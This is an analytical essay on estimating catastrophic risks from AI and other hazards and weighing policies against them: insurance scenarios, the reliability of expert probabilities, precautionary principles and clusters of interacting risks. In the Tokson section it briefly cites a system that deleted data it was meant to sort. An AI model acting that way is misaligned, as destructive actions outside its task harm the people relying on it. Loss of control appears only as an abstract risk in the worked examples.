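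A useful scenario includes a point at which someone could have prevented the loss. Underwriters can then price the event with and without a countermeasure, which is the comparison needed to estimate a policy's effect.

The main formal result concerns an analyst who doesn't write such stories. Let λ be the number of times a year that an imagined event would happen, ξ its average loss, and π the share of this risk that the analyst notices anyway. The analyst understates the expected yearly loss by

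(1 − π) × λ × ξ

and the variance of losses by

(1 − π) × λ × (σ² + ξ²)

where σ² is the variance in the size of a single loss. If an event would happen once a century and cost $1 trillion, its expected cost is $10 billion a year. An analyst who notices a fifth of the risk counts only $2 billion.

This follows almost directly from the assumption that the analyst overlooks part of the risk. It also measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates rather than the truth. If underwriters overprice a frightening story, an analyst who never read it may be closer to the right answer. Carpenter and colleagues try to prevent overpricing by keeping the writers and underwriters separate, so that the underwriters can be sceptical. They also prove that a best rule exists for when to stop writing stories. Roughly, the agency should continue as long as the better estimates and new countermeasures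 from the next story are worth more than the cost of writing and pricing it.

The model treats catastrophes as independent. This does not understate the expected total if each frequency already includes events triggered by other catastrophes, and if two events together cost no more than they would separately. But it can badly understate the chance of an extreme year. Suppose two events each have a 1% chance in a given year and would each cost $1 trillion. The expected cost is $20 billion a year however they are linked. The chance of losing $2 trillion in one year is 0.01% if they are independent and 1% if they always coincide. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness, and that damage to power grids could spread to financial markets. They think the model can be adapted to include such links.

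*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government run a similar exercise for AI, modelled on its terrorism insurance programme. For the terrorism programme, the Treasury writes a scenario each year, and all but the smallest of the relevant insurers must estimate their losses. At least 90% respond, and the programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time.

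The Treasury asks for losses but not for probabilities, so a direct copy of its exercise would supply ξ but not λ. Insured losses also omit much of what matters in a catastrophe. For an earlier scenario, a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, the Treasury let insurers assume that workers' compensation claims would cover only medical expenses. But the exercise could be a good way to measure how risks interact. If the Treasury also asked what the plane crash and the cyberattack would each cost alone, the answers would show how much worse the two events are together.

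Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI event could set off others and cause far larger losses than most terrorist attacks. They argue, however, that estimates for one disaster can inform estimates for similar ones, and that insuring against terrorism also looked hopeless in 2001. But in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) describes insurers as pulling back from AI. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry coordinates. For comparison, one attack on nuclear power plants modelled in the terrorism programme produced losses of more than $240 billion.

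### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

All these methods rely on somebody's judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judgements about the risk of human extinction are too poor to guide policy. They start from the principle that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons. They say a forecaster must therefore be able to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of the available methods provides such a justification.

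Past frequencies don't seem to help in estimating the probability of extinction from AI, because nothing like it has happened before. Insurers can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, but we can learn almost nothing from the extinction of other animals about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system. Past frequencies can help more with some of the steps that might lead to extinction, such as cyberattacks, which are common enough to study statistically.

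Theory doesn't help either. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but no comparable model exists for technology and politics. A defender of modelling could reply that a rough model may still show which of two policies reduces the risk more, even if it can't establish the total risk.

That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among people with strong records as forecasters, the median was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although they spent months trying to persuade one another.

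Track records can't settle the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and another who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

A wide range of estimates can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. For the present US population, at $10 million a life and before discounting, the cut would be worth about $10 trillion if the risk is 3% and $1.3 trillion if it is 0.38%. Either benefit would exceed the cost of a $500 billion policy. The assumed cut of a tenth is then the weak point of the estimate, because it is also a judgement.

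Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it, and because some scoring rules penalize forecasters much more for dismissing a real danger than for exaggerating a small one. In a footnote, they accept that there are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but they leave these out because they think people who want restrictions have to prove their case. This view about the burden of proof is not evidence that the risk is low.

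The essay concludes that governments should adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which it argues would probably increase the risk. One reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

This reply seems right. If it is, the essay gives good reasons to distrust any single figure, but it does not justify acting as though the risk were low.

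### Why the probability of doom is not a policy's effect

Another reader raised a separate problem, which is that a government couldn't work out what a policy would achieve from a probability of doom alone, even a reliable one. A forecast of an asteroid strike can leave out attempts to deflect the asteroid, so it provides a clear baseline for valuing deflection. AI risk has no such baseline, because people build AI and companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. Any forecast of doom therefore includes a guess about future safety work and regulation.

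Suppose a forecaster thinks a safety rule has a 90% chance of passing, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% with the rule and 11% without it. The overall risk is then 2%. A legislator who saw only the 2% might decide the rule wasn't needed, although by the forecaster's estimates it lowers the risk by 10 percentage points.

The probabilistic approach can still be useful for AI, because an analyst only has to compare two specific options, such as an existing law with and without an amendment, and doesn't have to imagine a world without any safety work.

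### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability does not distinguish randomness from ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. You can rule out only the two blank sides, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you estimated the probability from the sides you had seen, you would get 1/3.

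An expert can describe an AI risk with three numbers that add up to 1. C is the expert's certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C / (C + N).

Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The study didn't ask about ignorance, but these values would fit the two answers:

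| Group | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

The probabilities differ by a factor of 250, yet both groups see equally little evidence that a catastrophe will happen. They would disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't, to find out whether this is the real disagreement.

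Dependence between experts matters too, because they often rely on the same evidence. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts assign catastrophe a Belief of 4.5% and 6%, and both assign 70% to ignorance. If their evidence is independent, a standard rule combines them into a Belief of 7.8%, higher than either started with. If they have read the same articles, that rule would count the evidence twice, and a method closer to averaging gives 5.2%.

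Lohn admits that the rules for combining experts can give strange results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. The method is also hard to use in cost-benefit analysis. For the concerned group in the table, Belief is 0.05% and Plausibility is nearly 100%, and neither is a sensible number to multiply by the population. A government that stopped using probabilities would need another rule for making decisions, such as a precautionary principle. But the two extra questions take little effort to ask, and analysts could also use them to assess how strong the evidence is that a policy would work and how strong the evidence is that it wouldn't.

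### Reporting a range

An analyst who can't estimate the links between risks can still show how much they matter. The analyst lists the plausible causal structures, decides where the policy would act in each, and calculates the total risk with and without the policy. Each risk's individual probability is held the same across the structures, so any difference between their results comes from the structure.

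The table does this for a policy that halves the probability of A, when A and B each have a 10% probability before the policy. In the two cascades, either catastrophe can also start independently of the other. The last two rows use the earlier example in which both catastrophes depend on a reckless race between AI developers.

| Structure | Total risk before | Total risk after | Expected deaths prevented |
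|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are independent | 19% | 14.5% | 15.3 million |
| A sets off B 40% of the time | 15.6% | 10.9% | 15.9 million |
| B sets off A 40% of the time | 15.6% | 12.8% | 9.6 million |
| Race, and the policy prevents only A | 16% | 13% | 10.2 million |
| Race, and the policy makes it half as likely | 16% | 8% | 27.2 million |

A single-risk estimate would give 17 million in every row. The analyst should instead report a range of 9.6 million to 27.2 million and explain what produces each end. If the policy's cost equals the value of saving 5 million lives, the policy passes under every structure, and the analyst needn't settle which structure is right. If its cost equals the value of saving 12 million lives, the decision depends on the structure, and research into how the policy would work could be worth paying for.

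The separate probabilities are also uncertain, often by much more than the threefold range in the table. If A and B each had a 1% probability instead of 10%, every figure in the last column would be about a tenth as large. That could easily make the policy too expensive, but it would rarely change which of two policies does more good, whereas the causal structure can. A policy that halved B instead of A would prevent 9.6 million deaths if A sets off B, and 15.9 million if B sets off A. A government that can fund only one of the two policies would therefore learn more from studying the direction of the cascade than from refining the 10% estimate.

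## Precautionary principles and the arguments for and against them

A government that distrusts its estimates of a catastrophe's probability still has to decide what to do. Precautionary principles are rules for acting against a serious possible harm before its probability is well established. These rules differ so much that an argument for one may not support another.

### The main versions

The weak version of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, governments that face serious or irreversible damage may not put off cost-effective measures solely because the science is incomplete. The idea comes partly from cases like asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded such dangers for lack of scientific proof, and by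 the time scientists had established the link to harm, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the innovator. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) describes it as requiring regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm.

Maximin, a rule from decision theory, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A related rule, minimax regret, is to work out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, then choose the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

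Sunstein rejects the strong version but proposes two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). If a harm may be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. If the harm may be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst cases.

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, requires precautions to be proportionate to the threat. For each decision, a government specifies what kind of harm matters, how much evidence is enough, and what precaution follows. The precaution must be consistent, meaning that the same rule does not also count against it because of the harm it might do. It must also be efficient, meaning that it is the cheapest of the consistent precautions.

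A made-up decision shows how these rules differ. A company wants to release a powerful AI model, and nobody knows how likely it is to be dangerous. The government can allow a full release, allow a limited release that it can reverse, or ban the model. Outcomes are in trillions of dollars, compared with a world without the model:

| Option | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
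|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Limited release | +8 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The next table shows the choice under each rule. The choice under Steel's rule is based on the assumptions that a catastrophe means a loss of at least $50 trillion and that there is enough evidence of danger to justify a precaution.

| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
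| Weak version | Undecided | Only excludes lack of proof as an excuse |
| Strong version | Ban | The company hasn't shown that the model is safe |
| Maximin | Ban | Its worst outcome is the least bad |
| Minimax regret | Limited release | It can fall short of the best choice by only $5 trillion |
| Sunstein | Limited release | For $2 trillion, the government can still stop the harm later |
| Steel | Limited release | It is the cheapest way to avoid a catastrophe |
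| Expected value, 1% chance of danger | Full release | It averages $8.9 trillion, compared with $7.9 trillion for a limited release |

Sunstein's and Steel's rules agree here but can disagree in other cases. If a limited release cost $9.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion and the danger seemed remote, a government following Sunstein might consider it too expensive. A government following Steel would still choose it, because a ban would cost even more and losing $9.5 trillion doesn't count as a catastrophe.

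### Why act before the evidence is in?

One argument for precaution is that some losses are irreversible. A government can lift a restriction on a technology that turns out to be harmless, but it can't undo an extinction. In the example, a limited release costs $2 trillion if the model is safe and saves $95 trillion if it isn't, so it is better than a full release if the chance of danger exceeds about 2%. But this is an ordinary expected-value calculation that includes the value of being able to change course, so irreversibility doesn't by itself require a special principle. Restrictions can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die waiting for a delayed medicine.

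Another premise is that nobody knows the probabilities. If a government waits for a reliable estimate of the risk from AI, it may wait until after the catastrophe. But ignorance is rarely complete. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) gives the example of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. A government might have good reason to think that this would make a climate catastrophe less likely without knowing by how much. A rule that considers only the worst case unreasonably ignores such information.

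The case for precaution also relies on thresholds that can be crossed without warning. If risk jumps at some level of AI capability, a long period without harm is weak evidence that the next model is safe. This is a good reason to act early, but it does not support caution at every level of danger. In the earlier example of a danger index, lowering the peak by 5 barely reduced the risk when the peak was already far above any plausible threshold.

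Steel also argues from history that too little precaution has often done severe damage, while too much has blocked or delayed something useful in relatively few cases. The comparison is informative but probably biased, because we can identify people harmed by asbestos but not people whom an abandoned drug would have saved.

### Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme losses

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that unknown probabilities can undermine cost-benefit analysis. Past experience contains too few extreme disasters to show how likely they are. Allowing for this ignorance gives the probability distribution a fat tail, meaning that the probability of outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they get worse. Under his assumptions, the expected value of an extra dollar then becomes infinite, a result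 known as the Dismal Theorem.

An expected loss can be infinite even when worse outcomes are less likely. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion, η, is 2, the utility of consuming C is −1/C. Suppose consumption might fall to a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of its current level. Each further halving roughly doubles the loss of utility. If each outcome is 40% as likely as the one before, its contribution to the expected loss is about 20% smaller, and the total is finite. If each is 60% as likely, the contributions grow by about 20% at every step, and the total is infinite.

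William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover a wide range of uncertain situations. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Nordhaus makes the conditions explicit. Suppose the probability density of consumption C near zero is proportional to C^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is then finite if

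η < k + 2

With a k of 1.5 and an η of 2.5, it is finite, but with a k of 1 and an η of 3.5, it is infinite. A fat tail is therefore not enough by itself. (The expected value of an extra dollar is finite only if η < k + 1. The draft describes it as finite in the first case too, but by this condition it is infinite.)

Nordhaus also argues that the assumption about utility has absurd consequences. If losing all consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it will hit. But people accept very small risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

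Another objection is that the theorem does not model policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect the choice between policies, even if the expected loss from asteroids were infinite. Nordhaus also examined historical collapses in consumption and found that the tail of their distribution did not seem fat enough for the theorem to apply.

Weitzman avoids the infinity by putting a limit on the loss, similar to the value of a statistical life but for the end of civilisation. The answer then depends heavily on that limit, and the probability matters again. For AI, valuing the lives of all 340 million Americans at $10 million each gives a maximum loss of $3,400 trillion. A $10 trillion policy would then break even if it cut the risk of losing them all by about 0.3 percentage points.

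Weitzman's warning about extreme cases still applies to finite estimates. Jones's results, for example, depended heavily on the upper limit on the initial risk. Nordhaus suggests checking whether the best policy stabilizes as the analyst includes increasingly unlikely events. If a building code requires roughly the same distance from a fault line whether it allows for a 100-year or a 10,000-year earthquake, the extreme cases matter little, but they dominate the decision if the distance keeps growing as the code allows for rarer earthquakes.

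### Repeated exposure to ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when a loss would be one that no one could recover from. A gambler who risks everything on each bet will eventually lose everything, even if every bet has good odds. Taleb and his co-authors would reserve the principle for dangers that could spread through the whole system, so they apply it to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, where they think accidents would stay more local.

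If each exposure carries an independent chance p of ruin, the chance of ruin after n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each major AI release had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63% after 200 releases and over 99% after 1,000. Someone who judged each release separately might accept all of them.

The argument depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the first release carried a 1% risk and each later release carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never reach 2%. Societies learn to make technologies safer, although AI's growing capability could increase its risk.

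Even if the risk per release is constant, the argument supports changing how companies release models more than stopping any one release. Cancelling one of the 200 releases would lower the total risk by about 0.2 percentage points, while halving the risk of every release would lower it from 63% to 39%.

### Can precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein objected in 2003 that the strong version is "literally paralyzing", because every option, including inaction, carries some risk. Suppose that in the example above a natural pandemic might strike, and that the AI model would help to contain it. The loss from the pandemic would be zero after a full release, $20 trillion after a limited release and $80 trillion after a ban. Nobody can prove that any of the three options is safe, so the strong version, applied consistently, rules out all of them.

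Critics combine this with a complaint about the weak version, which they call trivial because no sensible person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel considers several replies to the charge of paralysis and rejects them:

- A government could ignore any danger that falls below a fixed standard of evidence. But the evidence that a precaution is harmful may meet the standard too.
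- It could consider only the danger that the precaution is meant to prevent. For instance, giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, even if it encourages resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to leave the resistance out of the decision.
- It could treat the duty not to cause harm as stronger than the duty to prevent it. But a regulation is itself an act, so any harm it causes would breach the stronger duty.

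Steel's own reply is the consistency test. With a cutoff of $50 trillion, the test excludes both a full release and a ban in the extended example, because each could cause a catastrophic loss, but it allows a limited release. Steel uses the same reasoning to defend a carbon tax. Climate change could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective tax would lower world GDP in 2050 by an estimated 1% to 3.5%, which Steel doesn't consider a catastrophe.

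This works only if people agree on what counts as a catastrophe. With a cutoff of $10 trillion, the limited release would fail the test too, and Steel's principle would justify none of the three options. A reviewer of the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Steel leaves the word "catastrophic" vague and gives no way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The reviewer also worries about counting the same harm two or three times, because Steel wants precaution to influence the science, the choice of decision rule and the rule itself. For example, scientists might report a cautious estimate of an AI model's danger, and regulators might then add a safety margin without knowing that the estimate already contained one.

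### Maximin and probability

In the original two-column table, a government that follows maximin bans the model even if there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that it is dangerous. The government gives up almost $8 trillion to avoid a $5 trillion loss that would almost certainly not happen.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids such results by limiting maximin to cases where nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe and requires giving up very little, and every alternative might lead to catastrophe. Steel replies that these cases are too easy. Many other rules would also recommend the precaution, so the cases don't show which rule to follow when precaution requires giving up a lot or might not work.

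Although maximin can favour an expensive ban, it can also recommend too little precaution. In the invented example with two risks, it assigns no benefit to a safeguard that cuts the probability of losing control (A) from 10% to 9%, however cheap, because the worst outcome, the death of everyone, is still possible. Even eliminating A wouldn't improve the worst outcome while an AI-assisted pandemic (B) remained possible.

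### Stefánsson's impossibility results

Most defenders of precaution would accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe if the ordinary benefits were large enough, as most people seem to do when they support AI research. A precautionary rule could allow such trade-offs by disregarding small increases in catastrophic risk, or any catastrophic risk below a set limit. Stefánsson proves that both approaches create problems.

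Suppose a government refuses any increase of one percentage point or more in the chance of catastrophe but weighs smaller increases against their benefits. Policy X carries a 1% risk. Policy Y carries a 1.6% risk and brings large medical benefits, so the government prefers it to X. Policy Z carries a 2.2% risk and brings further benefits, so the government prefers it to Y. But Z is 1.2 points riskier than X, so the government must also prefer X to Z. Its preferences are circular, so whichever policy it chooses, it prefers another.

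A fixed limit avoids the circle, but it can lead a government to approve two technologies separately that it should reject together. Suppose the government approves anything with less than a 2% chance of catastrophe. Two AI models each carry an independent 1.5% risk, and neither affects the other's benefits. Each is under the limit alone, but together they carry a risk of almost 3%, so the government should reject the pair. Stefánsson describes the same problem with farm chemicals. To be safe, a regulator would have to consider every chemical that anyone might ever propose, rather than judge each one when a farmer applies to use it.

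The proofs require only judgements that one outcome is more likely than another, not numerical probabilities. They also assume that some benefit can at least make up for some increase in catastrophic risk, and that risk can rise far enough to trigger the precautionary rule. Steel objected that an earlier result by the philosopher Martin Peterson required a benefit that exactly offset the risk, which makes little sense when people have only rough rankings. Stefánsson's version doesn't need an exact balance.

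Defenders of precaution can still escape Peterson's results by refusing all trade-offs, but then they would have to reject enormous benefits to avoid a tiny increase in risk. They could also give up one of the other conditions. According to Stefánsson, Steel reads the results as showing which principles of standard decision theory defenders must reject. The results don't cover versions of the precautionary principle that only govern how people frame a decision or what they should believe, and they have little bearing on cases where nobody can compare any likelihoods. However, Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to deep uncertainty and to values that people can't measure on a common scale.

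A regulator with circular preferences could approve a series of slightly riskier AI models, each for good reasons, and end up accepting a risk it would have refused at the start. Capping the total risk would prevent this, but approval might then depend on which company applied first.

### Regulating AI without a reliable probability

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that governments should adopt meaningful AI regulation now rather than wait for precise risk estimates. The article is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to justify restrictions. Tokson points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He argues that when a new technology creates a non-trivial risk of catastrophe, governments should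 follow maximin, choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He adds that most AI experts think AI creates such a risk. Tokson describes California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most capable models, as a small step in the right direction. The governor later vetoed the bill.

Tokson also argues that the estimates can be based on evidence. People can judge how likely AI is to surpass humans from the games and tests where it already has. They can judge how likely it is to pursue the wrong goals from past failures, such as a system that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it instead. To assess the danger to humanity, Tokson uses the many species that people and invasive animals have driven to extinction. Tokson would multiply the probabilities of these steps but doesn't mention that each probability has to be conditional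 on the earlier steps.

Tokson is right that uncertainty doesn't rule out regulation, but that is only the weak version of the precautionary principle. Maximin doesn't support a bill like SB 1047, because safety requirements would make a catastrophe less likely but not impossible, so the worst outcome would stay the same. The survey evidence is also less clear than Tokson suggests. Tokson says that a majority of experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more, but the median in the survey that Jones cites was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

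The case for regulation is stronger as an argument about expected harm, or about giving up a reasonable amount to insure against harm. Tokson allows for this by accepting that regulation might be unjustified if the lost innovation outweighed the harm prevented.

Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development do more harm than good, because they block useful products and add to the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would create single points of failure, and that governments should instead make society better at withstanding accidents and attacks.

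The lost benefits alone would have to be very large to decide the case against restrictions. Suppose a restriction delayed medical advances and 200,000 Americans died as a result. It would still save as many American lives as it lost, in expectation, if it cut the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country by about 0.06 percentage points. The claim that restrictions increase the danger matters more, because if it is true, no estimate of the danger, however high, can justify them.

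One objection to precaution is that restricting AI development can make many institutions depend on the same few systems. Allowing only three companies to build advanced models would have this effect. Requiring every developer to test its safeguards and report failures need not, provided that smaller companies can afford to comply. The objection is therefore much stronger against bans and exclusive licences than against testing requirements.

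## Policies that cover a cluster of risks, compared with single-risk estimates

A government can apply a precautionary rule or a cost-benefit test to one catastrophe or to several together. A cluster of risks is a set of catastrophes that share a cause, a safeguard or a consequence. What they share affects which policies look worthwhile.

### What defines a cluster

A reckless race between AI developers would make both loss of control and an AI-assisted pandemic more likely, so the two risks share a cause. They can also share a safeguard, since security that stops thieves from copying a powerful model protects against both a stolen copy escaping control and a pathogen made with its help. Catastrophes with unrelated causes can share a consequence. Nuclear war, a volcanic eruption and an asteroid could each block enough sunlight to ruin harvests, so food stockpiles would help after any of them.

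One catastrophe can belong to several clusters. B shares a cause with A, but the same vaccines and hospitals are used against both B and natural pandemics. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of an equally deadly natural pandemic, and that all three risks are independent. A vaccine programme would lower each pandemic risk by a fifth. An analyst who counted only the two AI risks would find that the programme lowers the total risk by 1.8 percentage points. Counting only the two pandemics would give 3.6 points, and counting all three risks would give 3.3.

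### Whether existing frameworks analyse interaction

Researchers usually study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately, although these dangers interact, according to a report on systemic risk by Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues. An article in Breaking Defense similarly criticized US agencies for having different priorities and resources for each threat.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on global catastrophic risks every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the "cumulative" risk over the next 30 years and, where feasible, separate estimates for the most worrying threats. The list of required contents doesn't mention how the threats affect one another, although any calculation of cumulative risk has to make some assumption about this.

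The law also requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, even if infrastructure fails for a long time. Because different catastrophes can share this consequence, officials can write much of the strategy without knowing which one will occur.

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) devotes a chapter to each of six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its list of tasks omits an estimate of the hazards' cumulative risk. Willis and colleagues explain that a focus on probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal", because the evidence is thin and the hazards are very different.

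The figures they collect support this. The chance of a supervolcanic eruption is about 0.2% over 30 years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%, and at a constant annual risk, 80% over the century would mean about 38% over 30 years. Even without AI, a cumulative estimate would depend almost entirely on which figure for nuclear war the analyst believed.

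Willis and colleagues briefly discuss how the risks interact, but they don't estimate how strong any link is. A severe pandemic could raise the risk of war, for example, and a society weakened by either might fail to deflect an asteroid. AI could help more people start a pandemic, but it could also speed up vaccine development.

Their advice relies more on interactions between hazards than their analysis does. They favour measures that work against several hazards at once, such as civil defence and stronger government institutions, because these cost less overall and may help against dangers nobody foresaw. They suggest some of these measures might help against all six hazards. However, in their table of options they mark response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the possible outcomes are so uncertain. This makes it unclear how much general preparedness would help with AI.

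The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies that sign it should manage the most serious risks from their own AI models. Before a major decision such as releasing a model, a company lists the risks the model might create. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, these include risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society. The company then estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and adds safeguards until the level of risk is acceptable across all of them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

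None of these steps involves estimating how one risk would change another. A company that judged each risk against a separate limit would also run into the problem Stefánsson found with fixed limits, because individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable total. A process in which each company assesses its own models also seems badly suited to dangers that arise between companies, such as a race.

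Interaction is the main theme of the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops attended by more than 300 people. It argues that AI risk doesn't belong to any single field, such as biosecurity or nuclear weapons, but comes from capable tools interacting with the institutions and infrastructure around them. It uses a formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

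AI could increase all three by making attackers more capable, making systems harder to understand, and leaving less time to respond. If it raised each by 20%, the risk would rise by 73%.

The formula describes how the parts of one risk combine. An analyst who applied it to pandemics and then to cyberattacks would still need to know how often the two coincide. Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when attackers choose their targets. If one of two power stations is easy to attack and the other is impossible to breach, an attacker who picks at random succeeds half the time, but one who looks for the weaker station always succeeds, even though average vulnerability is the same.

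### Baum and Barrett's integrated assessment

Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, propose a single study of all global catastrophic risks and the actions that could reduce them. They measure the cost-effectiveness of an action as

(P₀ − P₁) / C × S

where P₀ is the probability of a global catastrophe without the action, P₁ is the probability with it, C is its cost and S is the severity of a catastrophe. For simplicity they treat every global catastrophe as equally severe, so S makes no difference when comparing actions. The government then looks for the set of actions that lowers the probability most within its budget. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, because it is like choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag.

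In the usual version of that problem, each item has a fixed value, but the value of a safety measure can depend on which other measures are chosen. If A and B always occur together because of a third factor, halving the risk of only one leaves the chance of at least one catastrophe at 10%. If a government halved both risks, and the two measures worked independently, it would prevent both catastrophes a quarter of the time and lower that chance to 7.5%. For this kind of reason, Baum and Barrett recommend that analysts study systems of risks and suites of actions, instead of each risk and its remedies in isolation.

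They sort the risks into four groups: environmental change, technology disasters, large-scale violence and natural disasters. They do this partly because the same remedies often work within a group. For example, they cite a proposed treaty that would set common rules on laboratory safety and scientific publication for all dangerous new technologies. But they put AI among the technology disasters and bioterrorism under large-scale violence. A and B would therefore fall into different groups, and an analyst who kept to those groups could miss part of the benefit of restricting access to AI models.

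Some remedies work across all four groups. Spare capacity in supply chains could keep civilisation going during many kinds of disaster, and local food production could help survivors if civilisation collapsed. Baum and Barrett think such resilience helps with every catastrophe except those that kill everyone at once, which might include a takeover by superintelligent AI. It would not help in the invented example, where either catastrophe kills everyone. Its value is hard to estimate even for survivable disasters, because the aftermath is the part of a catastrophe that researchers understand least.

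One action can also reduce some risks while increasing another. A superintelligent AI, for example, might cause a catastrophe or help prevent all the others. If launching one carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and success would remove every other danger, the launch would lower total risk only if those other dangers together posed a risk of more than 10%. An analyst needs to consider both, because the AI risk alone would always favour not launching, whatever the size of the other dangers, and the reverse is true of considering only the other dangers. The comparison also has to include waiting, since more research might make a later launch safer.

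### A narrow policy and a broad one

Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally expensive policies. Policy X halves the probability of A and doesn't act directly on B. Policy Y weakens a cause that A and B share, lowering each probability by 30%, from 10% to 7%. The table shows by how many percentage points each policy reduces the probability of at least one catastrophe.

| How A and B are linked | Total risk before | Reduction from X | Reduction from Y |
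|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| A race makes both more likely | 16% | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| A common cause makes them always coincide | 10% | 0 | 3.0 |
| B causes every A | 10% | 0 | 3.0 |
| A causes every B | 10% | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Two risks can share a cause and still be independent if that cause is present in every future, as weak security at AI companies might be. The cause then raises both risks without making them coincide more often than they would by chance. The second row uses the earlier example in which a race has a 25% probability, and Y makes that race 30% less likely.

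A single-risk estimate for A would favour X in every row, because X lowers A by 5 points and Y lowers it by only 3. Adding Y's separate effects on A and B would give 6 points and favour Y in every row.

Y is the worse choice only when A causes every B, because X then prevents the pandemics as well. If the analyst thinks the risks are either independent or linked in this way, X is the better choice only if the probability that they are linked is more than about one in three.

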